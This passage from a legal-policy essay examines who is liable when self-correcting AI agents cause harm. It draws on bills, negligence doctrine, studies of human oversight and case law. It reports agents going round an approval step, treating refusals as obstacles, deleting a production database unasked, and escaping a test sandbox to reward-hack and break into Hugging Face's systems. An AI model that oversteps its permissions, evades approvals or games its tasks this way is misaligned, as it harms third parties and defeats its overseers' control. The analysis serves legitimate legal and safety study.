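Such agreements decide who bears a loss among the companies that sign them, but they do not reduce what a stranger can claim. Suppose Z wins $2 million from Y, and Y's contract with the model developer limits the developer's liability to $100,000. Y can pass on only $100,000 and must bear the other $1.9 million. Z never agreed to that limit, so if the developer was also careless, Z can sue it directly for the full loss. The developer can then try to recover from Y if their contract allows, but it will recover very little if Y is bankrupt by then.

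Alice could also owe Z money for breach of contract, even though she was careful. She stored her document with Z, so they had a contract, though it was not about the agent. Cloud providers' terms commonly forbid customers to interfere with their systems, and a customer may be liable for breaking such a term without having been careless. For Alice to be liable, a court would have to treat the break-in as her act, which it might not do.

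### People who chose the agent and people who did not

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, uses economic analysis to ask who could have reduced the harm, and distinguishes people who chose to rely on an agent from outsiders who had no choice.

One example is a client who uses an AI tool in place of a lawyer. The client can check the tool's answers or keep paying the lawyer for difficult questions. If the client bears the losses from relying on the tool too heavily, they have a reason to rely on it only as much as its reliability warrants. The developer would then mainly need to provide accurate information about the tool, and well-informed customers would choose the better tools.

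But developers cannot fully predict what their agents will do, so they cannot fully inform anyone. Herbosch therefore wants liability to give developers a reason to improve their products as well as describe them. For very complex applications, such as self-driving cars, this probably means strict liability, reduced if the customer was careless.

A patient may not know that their doctor uses AI to read scans, and a cyclist may not know that the car that hit them was partly self-driving. Making them bear the loss does not improve safety, because they cannot change their behaviour in response. Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer. Strict liability would be too rigid for the deployer, whose duty should instead rise with what it knew about the agent's limits. In simple cases where a deployer has all the relevant information, its liability might be close to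 strict anyway.

The framework thus supports a negligence rule for the people who put agents to work, but much less for the companies that build them. It also gives developers a good reason to disclose their agents' limitations, since each limitation they explain adds to their customers' responsibility. If the Australian gym member knew how his agent had made the first booking, he had better information than any manual could give him, while the stranger who lost a place on the waiting list had no information about the agent.

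Herbosch's one reservation about making the companies pay for all the harm is that they may invest too little, because they earn only part of the benefit their products create. A safer car, for example, also benefits cyclists and other drivers who paid nothing for it. Herbosch suggests that society carry part of the cost through compulsory insurance or subsidies. This argument is reasonable for cars and medical research but weaker for Alice's assistant, because the benefits of booking a class go almost entirely to Alice and the company she pays.

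### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It combines fault-based and strict liability and treats developers very differently from deployers.

A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over a product's design, instructions or warnings, or if the product did not meet an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in foreseeable use or misuse, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

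The bill's definition of design matters for agents that find their own methods because it includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", along with the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning. So Y could not easily argue that the break-in had nothing to do with its design. It might still try, because the definition begins with characteristics that are "intended or known".

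The strict-liability provision is also unclear. To prove a careless design, a claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed, but the bill does not specify whether the same requirement applies to a "defective condition". If it does, strict liability adds little to the rule on careless design. Otherwise, claimants will rely on strict liability whenever they can, and most claims under a bill that appears to be based largely on fault will not require proof of fault.

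The bill places no general duty of care on deployers, who are normally liable only for substantial modification or intentional misuse. A company that carelessly gives an agent too much access has done neither, so its victims would need to sue under state negligence law, which the bill leaves in place except where the two conflict.

As an exception, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If a solvent developer is before the court, the judge must release a deployer that has neither modified nor misused the product. A deployer that pays for the developer's fault may claim the money back, but a bankrupt developer is unlikely to repay much.

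This exception could apply to Alice, whom the bill would treat as a deployer. If the companies behind her assistant failed, she might have to pay for a defect she could not have discovered. The exception was probably meant for businesses, but the bill does not exempt consumers. Making her pay would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people should answer only for their own carelessness.

In other respects the bill would help both Alice and the victims. Terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, and Y's disclaimer might be one of them. The definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would cover the victims' losses from identity theft. It is unclear whether Z could sue. The bill defines a claimant broadly enough to include a company, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys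 general.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley originally planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reported. Recklessness is worse than ordinary carelessness because it generally means knowingly taking a serious risk. Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy in proposing a narrower law on agents that hack.

The senators announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state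 attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for attempts and conspiracies.

Developers face a standard close to negligence, while operators are liable only if they have actual knowledge. This difference matches each party's control fairly well, since a developer can test an agent for hacking skills and a consumer usually cannot. Alice would not be liable. Someone in the Australian gym member's position would be at greater risk of liability after the first booking, although knowing that an agent has exploited one flaw does not mean knowing that it will cause damage.

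Developers could seldom claim ignorance, because they know that capable models can find security flaws. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which IMDA's group found hard to answer. Murphy said the penalty for executives whose products caused damage might be jail, 葉 reports.

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. According to Roll Call, Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent, written with human offenders in mind, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. The bill avoids that problem in cases against developers by applying a test of what they should have known, but it would expose people to prison under a standard that nobody has yet defined. Judges might respond by interpreting "reasonable safeguards" leniently, which would also make it harder for victims to win lawsuits under the same provision.

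### When everyone was careful

The main objection to a negligence rule is that victims get nothing if everyone took reasonable care, and IMDA's group accepted that everyone might have done so in Alice's case. Z would then bear the cost of a break-in by someone else's product, and the people whose data leaked would bear their own losses.

Defenders can reply that the law treats other accidents this way. If a healthy tree falls on a neighbour's car in a storm, the tree's owner normally pays nothing. But no company sold the tree or profited from making it more independent, so the comparison gives their view only limited support.

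A better reply is that reasonable care covers the decision to give an agent so much freedom. IMDA's group noted that the degree of autonomy can be a design choice. If no available safeguard would reliably stop an errand assistant from breaking into servers, letting it run unfamiliar commands at all may have been careless. Weil doubts that courts will condemn the release of a whole system, and he may be right. They could more easily find that Y should have left out one dangerous capability because its risk outweighed its value to users.

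Legislators could also have courts presume that a company was careless unless it proved otherwise, or require it to keep records that victims could use. IMDA's group suggested both, along with simpler and faster ways for consumers to settle disputes. These measures would help a victim who cannot prove carelessness that occurred, but not if the company's records showed that it had done everything a court could reasonably ask.

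In those cases, compulsory insurance of the kind Herbosch mentions could compensate Z even if no one was at fault. If developers pay the premiums, and riskier agents cost more to insure, the result is close to strict liability, with an insurer handling the claims.

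## Whether a person can still supervise a self-correcting agent

Each of the four views depends on how much control people keep over an agent once it is running. If users can realistically supervise their agents, it is fair to treat them as in control, or to reduce what the maker owes when users were careless. If they cannot, a law that assumes they can will hold them responsible for failing to do something nobody could have done.

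### Three kinds of control

A person can control an agent by setting its task and permissions beforehand, watching it work, or stopping it. Alice set a payment limit and told her assistant to ask first, but she could not watch or stop it because she was asleep. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they start supervising an agent when they configure it and plan its work, and continue with checks afterwards.

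Self-correction mainly makes it harder for a person to supervise an agent by watching it. An agent that keeps revising its approach makes many small decisions that a person used to make, faster than anyone can review them. Suppose an agent takes 300 clicks and commands to book a class, and each takes 20 seconds to check. Checking them all would take 100 minutes, far longer than booking the class by hand.

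Self-correction also hides signs of trouble. An open-loop program usually stops and displays any error it encounters, but a closed-loop agent tries something else and may report only that it succeeded.

A stop button can work however clever the agent is, but a person usually has to be watching the agent to see a reason to press it. They may also press it too late. By the time a user notices a flood of messages like the one Chris Boyd's assistant sent, people have already received them.

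### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2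 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking by one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a video throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. A person could have prevented this crash, but staying ready for such a moment is much harder than responding to it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. Research across several industries has found that people are worse at noticing failures when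 a system rarely fails, so improving a system can make its supervisor less watchful. Vasquez was also careless in an ordinary way, because she was streaming a video at work and Uber prohibited using a phone in the car.

Even willing drivers need time to take back control. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people travelling at 70 mph to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been reading. They probably chose to take some of that time, but a warning period based on the average driver would be too short for the slowest.

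People who supervise software agents rarely face a deadline of seconds. Their problem is noticing that something has gone wrong at all.

### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice a coding agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that passed the checks despite a defect, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did, and physiological signals such as heart rate.

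Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even though they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that did not expose the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted what they saw, so a court could not have judged the quality of their supervision by how active they were.

This is a serious problem for closed loops. An agent that runs its own tests and edits the code until they pass removes the visible failures before anyone sees the result, leaving the kind of defect that participants missed. Good self-correction may still reduce the total number of errors, but a human reviewer is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

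Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed twelve regular AI users, who described similar habits. One said that once the AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless", and another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. The experiment was small, but its participants knew researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### Approvals and interruptions

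Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. New users automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within a few months, although the typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

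Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving individual actions and monitor the work instead. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that these users would catch something dangerous. They most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm to somebody else. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

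Agents had less human supervision on more complex tasks. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was.

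Only 0.8 per cent of those customers' agent actions appeared irreversible, so someone who stopped an agent late could often still repair the damage. But nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version does not undo the harm to a third party who has lost a place in a class or whose documents have leaked.

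Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure does not prove carelessness, because most requests may well be harmless. But a court would have trouble telling from a record of approvals whether the user read each request or clicked without reading.

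Independent research suggests that professionals have only a partial view of what their agents do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure what the agents did out of view. How closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time available. A consumer like Alice would probably understand less.

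### The moral crumple zone

Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment for the Tempe crash. Polk (2019), an Arizona prosecutor, concluded in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, and that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

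The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had contributed. The company had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

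In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the crash to illustrate how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after frozen speed sensors made the autopilot disconnect. Much of the American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although they had taken over suddenly amid conflicting alarms.

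The term fits Vasquez only partly, because she had time to prevent the crash and a clear duty to watch. It was fair to hold her responsible, but it is harder to defend treating her inattention as separate from the company decisions that made it more likely and more dangerous. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019), so Vasquez received the criminal punishment but did not pay the compensation. Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

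Operators are not always blamed when a machine causes harm. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The manufacturer was blamed, partly because the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Alice was in a similar position at midnight because she had no indication that her assistant had left the booking site.

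### Supervisors on paper

A company can also use its documents to shift blame to the user. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how the manual tells the user to supervise the system and correct its mistakes, and the contract limits the company's liability if the user doesn't. When the system goes wrong, the company blames the user for not intervening. Tesla's manual, for example, told drivers to be ready to take immediate action at all times, even when using Full Self-Driving.

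Tschider argues that courts should not enforce contracts that shift liability for AI onto individuals, though they may still enforce contracts that shift it between sophisticated organisations. People tend to trust automated systems too much and usually lack the information to challenge them. Companies often add a human supervisor without designing the system around what that person can do. A company that can pass the loss to its customers also has less reason to test its product.

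This is persuasive for consumers, but it does not fully protect the company. Contracts cannot remove a stranger's claim, and the jury in *Benavides* held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver was supposed to be watching. The manual can still help the company in such a case because it is evidence that the user was careless, and a jury may therefore reduce the company's share of the liability.

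### How people divide blame

In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of the car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

When supervision fails, the agent has usually made a mistake and the person has made another by missing it. If jurors think as Awad's participants did, they will tend to give the supervisor the larger share of the blame.

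Peng Liu and Yong Du found a bias against machines in a different situation, where participants compared crashes that the automation caused with equivalent crashes that the human caused. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought the victims should receive more compensation. A company may therefore do much better in court if it can also point to a human mistake, which gives it a reason to keep a nominal supervisor.

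Neither study reproduced the evidence, judge's instructions and jury deliberation of a real trial. The *Benavides* jurors had all three and put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, but that is a single verdict about a car.

### Limits set beforehand

Companies can reply that nobody needs to watch an agent constantly, because users choose how much to delegate. Users can withhold a password, cap spending or make the agent work on a copy of their files. This is often a good answer, because giving an agent more access than its task needs is careless in itself. It is a weaker answer when the user is an employee whose manager chose the agent and its settings.

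Setting good limits is also difficult. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared human approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that users wrote about which consequences to allow. The users' policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Human approval did not reliably prevent overreach either, since people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

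Users write limits with particular methods in mind, and a self-correcting agent may find others. It may treat a refusal as an obstacle and reach the same result with a different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. A barrier outside the model doesn't rely on the agent's compliance, but Alice's payment limit didn't stop a break-in.

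### Duties that people can perform

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that regulators who require supervision that people cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Htin applies Judge Learned Hand's formula to the problem, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

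Suppose one errand in 100,000 leads to a break-in that costs $1 million, an expected loss of $10 per errand. Watching all 300 actions would take Alice 100 minutes, which most people value at more than $10, so she would not be careless if she did something else. If Company Y's customers run a million errands a year, it can expect ten break-ins costing $10 million in total. If a technical block would prevent half of them for $500,000 a year, the company would be careless to leave it out. These figures are invented, but unlike a user, a company can spread the cost of a precaution over all its customers.

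Users can reasonably be expected to choose a suitable task, grant only the access the task needs, and read an occasional clear request about something important. They should also stop an agent once they know it is causing harm, and take more care after a warning, as the Australian gym member perhaps should have done. It is unrealistic to expect them to follow every step the agent takes or find a defect that passed all the tests.

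A business that relies on employees to supervise its agents should have to do more, because it controls their workload and training. Htin suggests rehearsing failures with them and having them record their own judgement before they see the system's. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. Developers can help by having agents request approval only for actions that matter and report the obstacles they worked around, since people notice visible failures much more reliably than hidden ones.

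Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, and should not require them to approve every action. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on approvals supports its position. Courts should still ask for proof that the supervision works. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers catch. If an employee approves 400 actions an hour and misses nine out of ten planted errors, the employer can hardly blame that employee for missing a real one.

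## Whether harm from a self-correcting agent is foreseeable

If people cannot follow each step an agent takes, courts have to ask what its developer, deployer and user could have anticipated before it started. In negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person in its place would have foreseen. A closed-loop agent makes foreseeability harder to judge because it can reach its goal through steps that nobody chose, and the companies behind it can then argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

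### Risk, type and manner

IMDA's group separated three things a defendant might foresee. A duty of care arises only if there was a foreseeable risk of harm to the claimant. Courts then limit compensation to types of harm that were foreseeable, such as physical injury or financial loss. The particular way the harm came about generally does not have to be foreseeable.

The classic case on whether the manner of harm must be foreseeable is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Singapore's courts follow. Workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. His claim succeeded because it was foreseeable that a child playing with the lamps might be burned, even though the explosion was not. Accidents rarely happen exactly as predicted, so few claimants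 would win if they had to show that the defendant foresaw every step.

IMDA's group discussed a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering had to approve any change but was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way round the approval step and released the fix. IMDA mentions no damage, but suppose the fix was faulty and stopped the company's customers from taking orders for a day. The risk would have been foreseeable, because faulty changes to live software often harm the people who rely on it. An outage and lost sales would also be an ordinary type of harm. Only the way it happened, with the agent bypassing approval, would be surprising, and that alone would not defeat the customers' claim.

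How the harm happened can still matter when a court decides whether anyone was careless, because the rule about manner helps a claimant only after carelessness has been shown. The workers in *Hughes* had neglected an obvious danger, but if the software company had tested the agent's fixes properly, its only failing might be not blocking the workaround. Whether that was careless depends on whether the company should have expected the agent to look for one.

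Whether harm is foreseeable also depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might not foresee theft but would foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades, and so could still be liable. This stretches the category, because it groups theft from strangers with losses of money that somebody chose to risk. IMDA accepts that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the method that caused it. In Alice's case, a court would almost certainly find the harm foreseeable if it described it as "financial loss", but might not if it described it as "a longer outage at a cloud provider". "Damage from unauthorised access to someone else's computer" would be a fairer description, because a developer can test for that danger.

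### Unpredictability as an excuse or a warning

Developers can argue that they should not be liable for an act nobody could have predicted. A company cannot test for behaviour it has no reason to imagine, so holding it liable afterwards gives it little guidance on what to do differently. This argument gets stronger as agents take on more kinds of work. IMDA's group accepted that general-purpose agents may cause unforeseeable types of harm, and that existing law might then hold nobody liable.

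Some members replied that everyone in the business already knows that agents behave unexpectedly. On this view, unpredictability is a foreseeable risk, and whoever develops, deploys or uses an agent accepts it. They do not need to foresee the specific harm, just as someone who lets a horse loose on a motorway can foresee a crash without knowing which car the horse will hit.

Taken literally, this reply makes every harm an agent causes foreseeable, because it requires foreseeing only that "the agent may do something unexpected". Negligence would then become strict liability without any legislature having chosen it. The reply would also count against Alice, because Company Y had warned her about unexpected actions.

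It makes more sense to ask whether a defendant knew, or should have known, of an agent's particular tendency. A developer whose agents look for ways round blocked steps can test what they do when blocked and make them stop and ask, without knowing which step will be blocked or which way round the agent will find. Self-correction makes it easier to predict that an agent will look for another route, even though the route itself becomes harder to predict.

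### Whether the agent's act breaks the chain

A careless defendant can escape liability for harm from a later event if that event was so independent of the carelessness that the defendant should not be held responsible for its results. If a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and lightning then strikes the ambulance, the driver is not normally liable for the harm the lightning causes. Lawyers call the lightning an intervening cause, and a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability for that later harm. A superseding cause need not be a person's act, so an AI agent's lack of legal personhood does not settle whether its act can be a superseding cause.

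Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's autonomous act usually cannot break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. They suppose that the developer had rewarded the agent mainly for gathering data quickly, that its own tests had revealed the copying, and that it had installed only a weak filter. The copying is then "the very materialization of the risk the developer created", so it does not break the chain. They rely on the Restatement (Third), under which an intervening act does not relieve a defendant of liability if it falls within the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

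The same test gives sensible results in Alice's case. If Y saw the assistant go ahead without permission during testing and released it anyway, the release was careless because it risked events like the break-in. If Y's only mistake was a payment limit that didn't work, the break-in isn't the kind of harm that mistake risked, and Y would not be liable for it.

A user's deliberate act is more likely to break the chain of causation. Mukherjee and Chang would usually relieve a developer of responsibility when a user intentionally defeats strong safeguards, but not when the safeguards were so weak that misuse was foreseeable. They would not blame an innocent user for failing to stop something that the developer's design had hidden.

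They also reject strict liability, and would find no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour and poor safeguards did not enable it. But they define what a developer can predict very broadly, including risks the system has flagged in its logs and knowledge contained in the model's training data. A warning logged during testing is good evidence that the developer should have known of the danger, but one logged a second before the harmful act is much weaker evidence, unless the developer could have made the system stop whenever it produced a warning. A model trained on much of the internet has also processed descriptions of nearly every crime, so treating its developer as knowing all of them would again make every harm foreseeable.

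### What the programmer knew in Quoine

In *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about cryptocurrency trades at some 250 times the market rate, the court considered what the programmer had foreseen. B2C2's software offered ether at 10 bitcoin each if the exchange had too few orders to supply a normal price. On 19 April 2017, a fault at the exchange, Quoine, caused such a shortage and also forced other traders to close their positions. Quoine's system bought ether on their behalf at B2C2's price. Quoine then reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

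Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side knew the other was mistaken. But no human on either side had known the trades were happening. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, and held Quoine liable.

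The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. He had included the price partly to keep the software running and partly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To have known of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also thought the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

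Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He considered the answer obvious, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and said that people who used them had not agreed to be bound by a result that anyone would recognise as an error. The majority replied that the email was irrelevant because it showed only what Boonen had learned after the trades.

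Looking to the programmer makes sense for a deterministic program, because a court can trace the price back to the person who set it. Nobody directed Alice's assistant to break into a server, and it has no single programmer. The model developer, Y and Alice may all truthfully tell a court that they had not contemplated a break-in. IMDA notes that this could let those who control an agent disclaim liability because it behaved unexpectedly. The trial judge in *Quoine* had already said that the law would need to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

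Mance's test works better for an agent, since any reasonable person who learned of the break-in would see that something had gone wrong. But the test relies on hindsight, and most accidents look foreseeable afterwards. That makes it unsuitable for deciding who should have prevented an accident, though it is suitable for deciding whether to undo a bargain, where each side can return what it received.

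Two parts of the majority's reasoning are still useful for agents. The judges required knowledge of the type of mistake, not its details, because programmers "are not expected to be prophets". They also considered what the programmer or operator learned between writing the program and making the contract. Someone who discovers a problem and lets the program run to profit from it cannot rely on their initial ignorance. A similar principle would apply in negligence even without a profit motive, since reasonable care includes responding to what one has learned.

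### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is separate from its live service. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS lost its live database and the backups on that volume in nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

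PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. If one of the rental businesses sued, the agent's initiative would be a weak defence for anyone. The agent's reason for deleting the data was unusual, but every software company can foresee losing data, which is why companies keep backups.

The companies differed in what they knew beforehand. Railway knew how its interface worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway said afterwards that a deletion requested this way had run immediately "with no way to undo it", and it has since changed this. PocketOS knew that an agent was working on its systems but not how much access the credential it used would give, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent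 “deleted our production database* (2026). That report cautions that some details come from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, blames the coding agent, Railway's interface and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". His complaint about marketing doesn't establish what Cursor's maker or Anthropic knew about this tendency.

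PocketOS could plausibly say that it had not expected a routine task in a staging environment to destroy live data. The next software company will find that harder to say, because lawyers already use this kind of event to illustrate what agents may do. By May, IMDA's paper was already citing a coding agent's deletion of a company's database as an example of agents acting unforeseeably.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

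OpenAI's technical report on its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face is the clearest record of who knew what. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents looked for the answers outside that environment.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
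|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet during training | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and some disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Responders linked it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed late on 4 July after heavy use by agents | On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it |
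| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs | The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July |

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". The manner may well have been unprecedented, since the agents shared what they found and used previously unknown flaws. But the type of harm was not hard to foresee, because OpenAI was measuring the models' ability to break into computers and had isolated them to keep them away from other people's systems.

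OpenAI also knew about the underlying tendency toward reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. It calls this a "long-standing problem" that it has studied extensively. In its internal evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed with each other. If a persistent agent cannot solve a task legitimately, it can succeed only in ways its developer did not intend.

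OpenAI's best defence is that it repaired the weaknesses it found in early July, and that the agents then used a separate one nobody had known about. That argument mostly concerns how the harm happened, but it also bears on whether OpenAI was careless to resume the tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. A court could reasonably decide that question either way.

OpenAI would have a weaker argument if it claimed that its leaders were unaware of the earlier signs. Mukherjee and Chang point to an American criminal case in which the court combined what different employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge. In negligence law, failing to pass a warning to the people who could act on it may itself be careless. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted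 its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How foreseeability changes over time

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have known at the time, so the same break-in could be judged differently depending on when it happened. If Alice's assistant had broken into Z's servers in early 2025, Y might have persuaded a court that nobody expected a booking assistant to do this. By the end of 2026, Y would have to explain why the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents had not alerted it to the risk.

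Y could still argue that its product was different. OpenAI's agents included an experimental model it never intended to release, and they ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise other systems more than a hundredfold. This is a good reason not to assume that every assistant is equally dangerous. But if one unprotected errand in 1,000 led to a break-in, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 100,000, and a company that ran a million errands could foresee about ten break-ins.

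Nobody expects an ordinary consumer like Alice to read technical incident reports, so publicity raises the standard for companies much faster than for users. Relying on past incidents also means that negligence law protects later victims better than the first one, who may lose because nothing similar had happened before.

### Hacking law and the missing intent

A person who did what these agents did at Hugging Face could face prosecution. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that when an agent does it, "no one can yet say who is liable". Much of the difficulty is that hacking law requires a particular state of mind. America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or who knowingly transmits a program and thereby intentionally causes damage. An agent cannot legally have a guilty mind,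 and the people behind it may not have intended the access.

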